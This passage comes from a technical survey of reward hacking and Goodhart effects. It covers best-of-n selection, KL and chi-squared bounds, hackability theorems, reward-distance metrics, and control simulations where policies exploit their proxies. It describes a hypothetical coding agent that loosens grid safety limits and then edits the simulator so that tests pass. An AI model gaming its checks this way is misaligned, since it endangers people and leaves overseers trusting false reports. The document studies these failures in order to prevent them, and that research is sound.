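The fall is extremely slow, however. With ε = 0.1, which gives a correlation of 0.995, numerical integration of these formulas shows that selected outputs become worse than random ones only when selection is stricter than about one in 4 million. At a cutoff score of one million, average true value is still only about −3.8, and fewer than one output in 10²⁴ scores that high. Nobody could reach that cutoff by drawing samples, although an optimizer that constructs high-scoring outputs directly doesn't face the same limit. The theorem shows that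 no correlation below 1, and no bound on the error's variance, can rule out unlimited harm, but it gives little reason to expect such harm from this mechanism.

A difference in the spread of the error can do damage much sooner. Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n do worse than random choice if their spread is larger for bad outputs. Suppose that half of all answers are right. Right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation between score and correctness is 0.62, and a random right answer outscores a random wrong one 87 percent of the time.

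| Cutoff score | Right answers above it | Wrong answers above it | Share of right answers among those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 85% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.38% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 in a billion | 48 in a billion | 2% |

A score of 3 is four standard deviations above average for both groups, so selecting at that level is no better than picking at random. Beyond it, wrong answers take over. The reason is in the formula for the normal distribution. For an output with true value r and an error of standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the probability density at score s contains the terms

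−s²/(2σ²) + s·r/σ².

When s is large, the first term matters most, and it depends only on σ. True value appears only in the second term, which grows more slowly. As n increases, the true value of the best-of-n sample therefore approaches whichever value has the widest errors. If that value is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random draw.

Gui and colleagues simulated this with true values spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives a standard deviation of 1. The error's standard deviation was about seven times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. At correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, true value peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 respectively, then fell. At 0.5, it had fallen by 1.94 from its peak by n = 512. The peak can't have been higher than 1.73, so the result was below zero, the level of random choice. At 0.8, the proxy ranked 82.8 percent of pairs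 correctly, but true value still fell by 0.60 from its peak, although this doesn't show that the result was worse than random. At 0.9 and 0.95, true value showed no clear decline up to n = 512, although the theorem implies that it eventually falls to the minimum. When they reversed the pattern, giving the best outputs the largest errors, true value was highest at n = 512 for all six correlations.

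Unequal errors aren't always harmful. Multiplying the true value by a random factor makes the error larger for both very good and very bad outputs. In the simulations with evenly spread or normally distributed true values, this never caused a decline, because the errors were equally wide at both extremes and the higher true value of the good outputs gave them the top proxy scores. If the worst possible output is further from zero than the best one, the same kind of error drives best-of-n to the worst output.

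### Which results survive dependence

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi examine which conclusions about independent errors still hold when the error depends on the true value. They work out one case with light tails and one with a heavy-tailed error.

In the light-tailed case, true value and error follow a joint normal distribution. Let a be the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. If a is greater than b, the average true value of outputs that score above a high cutoff m is approximately

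m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This rises with m, as it does for independent normal errors. The correlation between score and true value among these outputs still goes to zero, which the paper calls benign because true value keeps increasing. The condition on the variances ensures that a + c, the covariance between score and true value, is positive. The size of the gain depends substantially on the sign of c. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of score predicts 0.8 more points of true value when c = 0, 0.68 when c = 0.4 and 1.33 when c = −0.4. In the last case, the proxy tends to score good outputs too low, so an output with a very high score usually has an even higher true value.

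This is consistent with what Gui and colleagues found about unequal normal errors. Under a joint normal distribution, the average error can change with the true value, but the spread of the errors is the same at every true value. The joint normal result therefore excludes the unequal spread that caused the failures in their simulations. Someone who checks only that a proxy's errors look normal overall, without comparing their spread for good and bad outputs, can't tell which result applies.

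In the heavy-tailed case, true value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error has a power-law tail, and its large values occur mostly when true value is small. Extreme selection therefore drives true value to 0, the worst possible value, whereas with independent errors true value would return to its mean of 1. A high correlation between proxy and true value doesn't prevent this. Scaling down the errors brings the correlation arbitrarily close to 1, but true value still falls to 0 under stronger selection.

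Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that true value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. This result depends on comparing errors at the same cutoff score, which fewer outputs reach when the tail is lighter. Their formulas also imply that under very strict selection, average true value is about equal to the fraction of outputs selected, however heavy the tail. The top one in a million would have about a millionth of the average true value of a random output. A heavier tail therefore has no advantage when selection is measured by the number of outputs drawn. Their example uses one specially chosen form of dependence, so it shows what can happen but not how common it is.

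### Features missing from the proxy

Errors can also depend on true value because the proxy leaves out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Skalse, Howe and colleagues explain in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that the proxy in that study depends on only some of the features that matter for the true objective. Optimizing it can make the true objective arbitrarily bad under assumptions that include diminishing returns to each feature and a tradeoff in which each further gain in one feature requires giving up more of the others.

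Suppose that a fixed budget of 1 buys two features in amounts x and 1 − x, and that true value is ln x + ln(1 − x). The proxy includes only the first feature, so it equals ln x. If x starts at 0.1, optimizing the proxy at first raises true value, because the first feature is scarce. True value rises from −2.41 to its maximum of −1.39 at x = 0.5, then falls back to −2.41 at x = 0.9 and to −6.91 at x = 0.999. The proxy keeps rising as x approaches 1, while true value falls without limit. In data from people with very different budgets, the two features could still be highly correlated, since people with more money can buy more of both, but optimization within one fixed budget increases the first feature by reducing the second.

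Part of the result follows directly from the assumption that improving one feature always means giving up some of another. Real situations often contain waste, which lets an optimizer improve one feature without giving up another. The model describes what happens once those improvements run out. In the model, a designer can avoid the worst results by repeatedly changing which features the proxy rewards as optimization proceeds.

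### How strict a safe proxy would have to be

Skalse and colleagues ask when optimizing a proxy could never do harm. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, and any change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

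One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out one room can never reverse a comparison. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rounding can cause the same problem. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

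Even the first proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A 10 percent chance of cleaning the attic earns 0.1 proxy points and always cleaning the kitchen earns none, but the owner would much rather have the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the available policies include all random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

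The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. Expected reward is the sum of these weighted counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so a reward function defines a direction in the space of counts. If two reward functions point in different directions and policies can vary freely, some small change in policy raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. This is still true among policies that come close to the best proxy reward, because they can still vary in every direction. It is also true among policies that are nearly deterministic.

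With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy usually exists. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any list with at least two policies whose counts differ, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the counts don't all lie on one line. The original condition fails for a list of two policies, whose counts always lie on one line. If one policy is truly better, any proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or ranks them the wrong way round, which makes it hackable. The same paper finds a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, with no matching guarantee for finite lists.

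These theorems set a very high standard and give little information about how likely harm is. A proxy with independent normal errors misranks many pairs of outputs, so it is hackable, yet more selection on it always raises expected true value. The definition also treats policies the proxy underrates the same as policies it overrates. A robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle do something with a low proxy reward and enormous true value, such as solving climate change, but training for dishwashing is very unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future definitions ignore small losses or account for how likely training is to reach each policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which compares the result with the base policy.

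Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these models to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating it before deployment.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues model a highly capable agent. Every possible outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer first gives the agent a proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, both rewards are consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

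Their safety threshold for catastrophe, V†, lies between the two reference points described earlier. The upper one, V₀, is the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy. The lower one, V̄, is the most that a capable agent achieves on average when it maximizes an unrelated reward function. More exactly, V† must be between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward in the unrelated case. Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for the agent to stay at or above the threshold:

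(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) bits.

Here D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities a and b. The number p measures how reliably an agent can bring about one specific outcome. For each outcome, we find the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could produce it, and average this over the possible environments. The largest of these averages is p.

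The paper's toy case shows where the formula comes from. Each outcome is safe or unsafe at random, and the outcomes fall into 1/p groups. Only one group will be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which one when choosing the proxy. The agent will produce the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome first in at least half of the groups on average. Facts about one group don't help with another, so the information needed grows in proportion to the number of groups. If 1 percent of outcomes are safe, the proxy needs at least 2.3 bits of information per group.

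Marklund and colleagues argue that the total is impossibly large in practice. For a coding agent, one outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs that might take terabytes to describe, and the designer might need to allow for millions or billions of alternatives. The bound on the total depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. With a billion groups and 1 percent of outcomes safe, it is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Even if only one outcome in a million is safe, it is about 1.1 gigabytes. Either amount would require billions of preference labels, since each comparison of two outputs supplies at most one bit, but in principle it would fit in a modest collection of text. The bound reaches terabytes per group only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes about as much information as describing it in full.

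In this model, the danger comes from competence. The untrained robot that falls over is harmless, but a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A more practical example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Random actions would do little damage, because the agent needs considerable skill to write a change that its human colleagues accept. A skilled agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would leave the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid any one such trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance.

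The set-up assumes this contrast between skilled and unskilled agents, as a gap between V₀ and V̄, without deriving it from anything more basic. The theorem shows what follows if the gap is large. If most of what a skilled agent could bring about were acceptable, V̄ would be higher and the theorem would require much less information.

Limited capability can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the best of the uninformed policies. They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure give an expected true reward above V₀, as long as those policies aren't always equally good in the true environment. This fits the earlier result that a small step of training on a positively correlated proxy raises true value. But the theorem doesn't give designers a way to find a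 suitable proxy and pressure, or to tell whether a given proxy is good enough.

The main theorem depends most on its assumption about generalization, which is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that one outcome is safe then gives no information about any other, however similar, so a high correlation on familiar outcomes is no evidence about unfamiliar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into categories, with the same true reward throughout each category but independent rewards across categories. Here p is the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a category. They argue that p would remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is doubtful for broad categories, because a competent agent could almost always find some way to keep the power on, even if it couldn't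 produce a given sequence of log entries. If such broad categories captured what people care about, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

The theorem also applies only when the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. If the designer instead watched the agent and corrected it, or the agent asked when it was unsure, the designer could supply information about only the outcomes that turn out to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way to reduce the risk without limiting capability, but they don't analyze it. Their theorem doesn't cover systems that stop learning before deployment either, because these no longer explicitly maximize a reward. Some researchers worry that such systems might still behave as if they were maximizing one, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when these systems would be safe.

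## Theory: worst-case regret and limits on optimization

The theorems on hackability and on information put no limit on how far the optimizer can go, and hardly any proxy is safe under that condition. Real optimizers usually start from a base policy and end a limited distance from it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, in this case, a known correlation gives a lower bound on the change in true value. The bound holds for every true objective consistent with that correlation, regardless of how the error is distributed or how it depends on the true value.

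### What a known correlation guarantees

An agent that acts over time can depart from its base policy by choosing unusual actions in familiar situations, or by getting into unfamiliar situations. The occupancy measure of a policy records both. It turns the weighted counts from the hackability proof into shares, one for each state s and action a, that add up to one:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

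The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight. Expected reward is the average reward weighted by these shares. For a chatbot that gives one reply, the state is the prompt and the action is the reply, so the occupancy measure is how often each prompt-reply pair occurs.

The floor uses the chi-squared divergence between the new occupancy measure μ and the base one μ₀:

χ² = E[μ/μ₀] − 1,

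with the average taken over the new policy. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Behavior that has become a million times as likely therefore enters the KL average as about 14 and the chi-squared average as a million.

Let ΔR and ΔS be the changes in expected true value and proxy score from the base policy, and let σ_R and σ_S be their standard deviations under the base policy. The theorem is

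ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) · (ΔS/σ_S − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

The proof starts by rescaling the true value R and the score S to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The leftover part of the score, S − ρR, then has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of distribution can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The leftover part can therefore contribute at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) to the gain in score, and the rest of the gain is ρ times the gain in true value.

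The highest possible floor is lower for poorer proxies, even though the formula divides by ρ, because the same inequality limits the gain in score to √χ². The floor is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, and this factor is 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5.

The theorem needs the new policy to avoid anything the base policy never does, since χ² would otherwise be infinite. It also needs the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a low test error supplies one: if the mean squared error on base outputs is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true value, then ρ is at least 1 − ε. (A slightly more careful version of their argument gives √(1 − ε), so an error of 10 percent guarantees a correlation of 0.95.)

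The floor may be useless even when improvement is possible. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy beats the base policy on both proxy and true value, but no policy has a floor above zero. In these cases, much of the proxy's variation comes from situations that the policy can't influence.

### The guarantee for best-of-n

For best-of-n on a single prompt, the ratio μ/μ₀ at score quantile u is n·u^(n−1), the weight from the quantile identity. Squaring it and integrating gives

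χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1,

which is close to n/2 for large n. If the scores are normally distributed, the gain in score is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The table is a calculation from the theorem on those assumptions, with all gains in standard deviations. The last column shows what would happen if true value and score were jointly normal.

| n | Gain in score | Guaranteed true gain, ρ = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, ρ = 0.99 | Jointly normal case, ρ = 0.9 |
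|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 1.40 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 2.34 | none | 1.57 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | none | 0.09 | 2.92 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee is strongest at around n = 8 and disappears by n = 64. At 0.99 it lasts until just after n = 1,000, and at 0.5 only until n = 5. The gain in score grows roughly like √(2 ln n), while the penalty grows like √n, so the guarantee eventually disappears for any correlation below 1.

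A vanished guarantee is not a demonstrated failure. In the jointly normal case, true value keeps rising long after the floor has dropped below zero. But some true objective with the same correlation does fail. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for the worst one and get a sharper floor. With m = ΔS/σ_S, it is

ΔR/σ_R ≥ ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²).

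At ρ = 0.9 and n = 8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.71 to 0.80, but the gain still reaches zero at the same n as under the first bound. The new bound can't be improved without more information, because the worst-case objective attains it. For best-of-64 at a correlation of 0.9, that objective rises with the score up to about the 94th percentile and then falls. It is below average in nearly all of the top 1 percent of scores, and best-of-64 does 0.10 standard deviations worse than a random draw.

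The earlier example with one defective output in a thousand comes fairly close to this worst case. Its correlation is 0.993, and the first bound, applied to its actual scores, guarantees a gain only until just below n = 500. True value does not fall below its starting level until n = 693.

That calculation uses the exact correlation. A tester who estimated it from 500 random outputs would probably get 1. The penalty term would then be zero, and the formula would imply that every gain in score was a gain in true value, at any n. The theorem is correct, but its input depends on rare outputs that an ordinary test sample can easily miss.

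### Small changes that add up over many steps

Language-model training usually penalizes changes in how the model chooses each action, rather than changes in the occupancy measure. The two penalties are equivalent for single replies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for agents acting over many steps, a penalty on action choices can't provide a similar guarantee, no matter how the designer scales it or which of a large family of divergences it uses.

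The counterexample has a state that the agent can leave but never return to. True value is higher if the agent stays, while the proxy is higher if it leaves. Two other states, where the proxy and true rewards agree, keep the overall correlation at any chosen level. With γ = 0.99, the base policy leaves with a probability of 1 percent at each step. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2 percent differs from it by only 0.004 nats per choice, but the share of time spent outside the state rises from a half to two-thirds. As γ approaches 1, the penalty for differing from the base policy shrinks towards zero, while the loss of true value stays the same.

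Laidlaw and colleagues expect this difference to matter for language models once training includes long conversations and tool use. Instead of a KL penalty, they subtract from the proxy reward a multiple of the square root of the χ² divergence between occupancy measures. This method did at least as well as a KL penalty in most of their simulations.

### Why a KL penalty gives no such assurance

Even for single replies, KL is too weak a measure of distance if scores have a heavy upper tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an average score above the target.

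The construction is simple. Choose a very high score t and give outputs above it a total probability of c/t, leaving the relative proportions on each side of t unchanged. The average score then rises by at least about c. The cost in KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(S > t)).

For a heavy-tailed score, −log P(S > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount goes to zero as t rises. Suppose that P(S > t) = t^(−3). A policy that produces scores above 10,000 once in a thousand replies raises the average score by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 replies gives the same increase with only 0.0003 nats. Best-of-2, by comparison, uses about 0.19 nats. With an exponential tail, where P(S > t) = e^(−t), raising the average score by c in this way takes about c nats, however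 large t is.

These policies give almost the same replies as the base policy, so their true value is almost the same. Kwa and colleagues show that the average of any light-tailed quantity approaches its base level as KL goes to zero. Together, the two results show that a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and essentially no gain in true value, even if error and true value are not independent. A third theorem extends the construction to language models. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so some token-by-token policy produces exactly the required distribution of replies.

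The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is large for these policies. In the power-law example, it is about a million for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so it rises as KL falls. This is why the correlation-based floor uses χ².

Training may not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues say that the low-KL policies are only one family among many that score well. If training maximizes reward minus a fixed multiple of KL, they think reward and KL are more likely to grow together, in which case true value might grow too. A bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the problem, and the two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit when true value and error are independent and light-tailed and true value has no upper limit.

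They consider the failure more likely when training holds KL at a fixed target. In their toy model, a system can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use up KL, and the easiest way to stay at the target is to let the quality of ordinary answers fall back to the base level. Clipping the reward would prevent this, but it can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

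Without independence, the favorable theorem can fail because extreme scores come from the outputs with the widest errors, as they did in best-of-n with unequal normal errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only outputs whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average have any error, so true value approaches one standard deviation above average instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as the average itself, but its formulas imply the higher figure.) Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

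### Distances that bound regret

A researcher who knows the true reward function, as in a simulated environment, can compare it with a proxy more directly. The aim is to bound regret, the true value that a policy loses compared with the best one available. Gleave and colleagues proposed the first distance between reward functions for this purpose, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

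EPIC compares two reward functions after removing differences that can't affect behavior. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ, doesn't change the ranking of policies because the added terms cancel along any path. EPIC removes these terms, calculates the Pearson correlation ρ of the two rewards, and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, and 0.99 gives 0.07.

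EPIC is therefore a correlation, but unlike the usual one, it uses a distribution that the researcher chooses. That distribution must include every state and action, so it covers even the regions that the base policy avoids. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the EPIC distance bounds the regret of optimal policies. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in environments not used to learn that reward.

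EPIC needs no knowledge of how the environment works because it draws s and s′ independently, but this means many of the transitions it scores could never happen. A learned reward has no training data for these transitions, and its values there are inaccurate, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). That paper's alternative, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities but comes with no regret bound.

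*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger criticism of EPIC, whose bound covers only optimal policies. It proves that under its definition of worst-case regret, EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound. This can happen because EPIC also compares rewards on impossible transitions. Two rewards that differ only on such transitions rank all policies identically but have a positive EPIC distance. The distance can also be tiny for rewards that are opposites everywhere the agent can go, if they agree on impossible transitions and both vary enormously there.

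STARC distances also remove these differences. Two rewards count as equivalent if their expected reward is the same for each state and action in the actual environment. The method then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. In the version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes, a distance near 0 means that the rewards rank policies in nearly the same order, and a distance near 1 means nearly the opposite order. Unlike hackability, which is a yes-or-no property, a STARC distance is small when the misrankings are small.

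Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret for all pairs of policies. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with it up to constant factors. However, computing a STARC distance requires the transition probabilities as well as both reward functions.

The constant factors can be very large. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, all weighted equally, and one worthless answer gets the highest score. EPIC and the Euclidean version of STARC both give a distance of 0.06. With a million answers, one of them defective in this way, the distance is 0.002. An unrestricted optimizer picks the worthless answer in both cases and loses all the achievable value, so the constant that converts distance into regret must be at least 17 in the first case and about 530 in the second. This constant grows with the square root of the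 number of answers, and the number of possible long texts is enormous. For a chatbot, the distance must therefore be extremely small to give much assurance.

### Training against the worst objective

Nobody can compute these distances outside simulations, because the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues instead train a policy to do as well as possible under the least favorable reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They do this by maximizing a single formula, their tighter lower bound. A second network estimates the ratio μ/μ₀ by learning to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the base policy's.

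They tested this on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model training, and compared the results with those of Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared method. Rewards are in standard deviations under the base policy, which scores 0.

| Environment | Worst-case reward, chi-squared method | Worst-case reward, max-min | True reward, chi-squared method | True reward, max-min |
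|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Language model | −1.8 | −0.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

Max-min training greatly improved the worst case in most environments but lowered true reward in three of the five. Every worst-case figure is still negative, so training did not fully solve the max-min problem. A solution would score at least 0, because the base policy scores exactly 0 under every reward in the set. The figures also leave out behavior that the base policy never showed, for which the worst possible reward has no lower limit. In traffic control, training the second network for longer reduced such behavior, and the max-min policy showed none.

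The designer must also choose a correlation to assume, and the results depend heavily on it. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the one with the best worst-case reward. The trained policy achieved a higher true reward than the base policy only at 0.3 and 0.4 in traffic control, and only at 0.7 and above in the pandemic simulation. They acknowledge having no principled way to choose the value when the true correlation is unknown, and suggest starting with a moderate one or estimating it from a sample of true rewards.

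Knowing more about the true objective can make a real guarantee possible. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. Under that assumption, worst-case performance was better than the base policy's by 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. The guarantee depends on having the right features, however. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the same policies using the features of the actual true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

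### Coverage and pessimism

A correlation-based floor compares the new policy with the base policy. Bounding regret requires a comparison with a good policy, and here it matters how often the base model already produces good outputs. Let π* be the good policy and π₀ the base policy. The coverage coefficient is

C = E[π*/π₀],

averaged over π*, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. If 2 percent of a model's answers are correct and π* gives only those, in their usual proportions, then C = 50.

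Cauchy–Schwarz again leads to a bound. Suppose that true values and scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the proxy's root-mean-square error on base outputs is ε. For any policy, the average score then differs from the average true value by at most ε·√(1 + χ²). In this example, best-of-n fails to draw a correct answer with probability 0.98ⁿ, so its regret compared with π* is at most

0.98ⁿ + ε·√C + ε·n/√(2n − 1).

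The first term is the risk of drawing too few answers, and it falls as n grows. The last term is the risk of selecting for errors, and it grows like √(n/2). With ε = 0.01, which means a correlation above 0.99, the bound is 0.49 at n = 50, falls to a minimum of about 0.19 near n = 220, and rises to 0.78 at n = 10,000. As before, a rising bound allows for failure but doesn't prove that it occurs.

A pessimistic method avoids the rise by charging each policy for its possible error. It chooses the policy that maximizes

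E[S] − ε·√(1 + χ²).

This quantity never exceeds the policy's true value, and for π* it is at most 2ε·√C below it. The chosen policy scores at least as high on this quantity as π* does, so its regret is at most 2ε·√C, or 0.14 in the example, regardless of computing power. The solution gives no weight to outputs that score below a cutoff and weights the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. Best-of-n and exponential weights favor the highest scores far more strongly.

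The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of past data and can't test its guesses. Liu et al. cite two earlier papers in that field that combine chi-squared penalties with worst-case optimization (Zhan et al., 2022; Huang et al., 2024).

Pessimism can't make up for poor coverage. If only one answer in a million is correct, √C is 1,000, and the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 0.0005. A proxy that scored every answer 0 would have an error of 0.001 on the same prompt, because nearly every answer is worth 0.

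## Simulations in which the true objective is known

In a simulation, researchers define both the proxy and the true objective, so they can calculate both for any policy. They can then see whether true value falls, by how much, and what the system does to cause it.

### A recommender that misjudges its users

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends one item to a user in each of 100 rounds. Each item is just a number, and so is the user's taste. The taste starts at 0.2, but every item the user consumes pulls it toward that item. After t rounds, the current taste is

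(α · 0.2 + the sum of the t items so far) / (α + t).

The addiction coefficient α sets how strongly the user holds to their original taste, so a user with a low α is easily swayed. After each item, the user says whether the next one should be higher or lower, and the algorithm shifts the next item by ω/t in that direction. The candidate algorithms differ only in their step size ω. An algorithm's value is the user's total satisfaction, which is greater the closer the items are to the user's current taste.

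The proxy and the true objective use the same formula, but α is 50 in the proxy and 5 in the true objective. After five rounds, the user's original taste still accounts for 91 percent of their current taste in the proxy, compared with 50 percent in the true objective. A company could make a similar mistake by testing its algorithm on a fixed set of past data, where recommendations can't change anyone's taste.

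El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and found a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the true objective. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986. That is less than 2 percent of the 56,539 achieved by the best algorithm, which a perfect proxy would have selected, even though this proxy was fairly good. The error also appeared to be heavy-tailed. Because the comparison is with the best algorithm, it doesn't show that the chosen one was worse than a random pick.

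The published equations don't reproduce these figures. With the step size of 0.19 that the proxy selected, the equations keep the item in round t within 0.19/(t − 1) of the user's current taste, whatever the addiction coefficient. Satisfaction in each round is 1/(0.00001 + gap²), so satisfaction in the last round alone would be at least 73,000. The simulation must have differed from its description, which makes it hard to say exactly what caused the failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider the example compelling evidence about real systems. They conclude only that nobody can exclude the risk, especially when an algorithm changes the people it serves.

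### Four control problems

Laidlaw and colleagues used more detailed simulators and measured true reward relative to that of a base policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) had already studied reward hacking in three of those simulators.

In a traffic simulation, computer-controlled cars join a highway from an on-ramp, where the other cars drive as people do. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. When training maximizes average speed alone, the controlled car stops on the ramp and never merges. Highway traffic no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rises, but everyone behind the stopped car waits indefinitely.

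In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of restrictions for a simulated population after seeing test results. The true reward counts health, the economy and the political damage restrictions cause, and the proxy leaves out the political damage. The base policy imitates a mixture of real government strategies and strategies researchers wrote by hand. In Pan and colleagues' version, the more capable policies imposed restrictions early, before the public could see many infections. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but such measures can provoke unrest.

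*Insulin.* The policy doses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes based on noisy glucose readings. The true reward is low health risk, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The base policy imitates a standard automatic controller. Optimizing the proxy lowers the doses and pushes glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

In a small gridworld, a robot earns true reward for the tomato plants it keeps watered. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. The base policy is trained on the true reward but has a 10 percent chance of taking a random action at each step, which leaves room for improvement.

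The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy in all four environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and insulin rewards in thousands. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy training without a penalty | Best run with a penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
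| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

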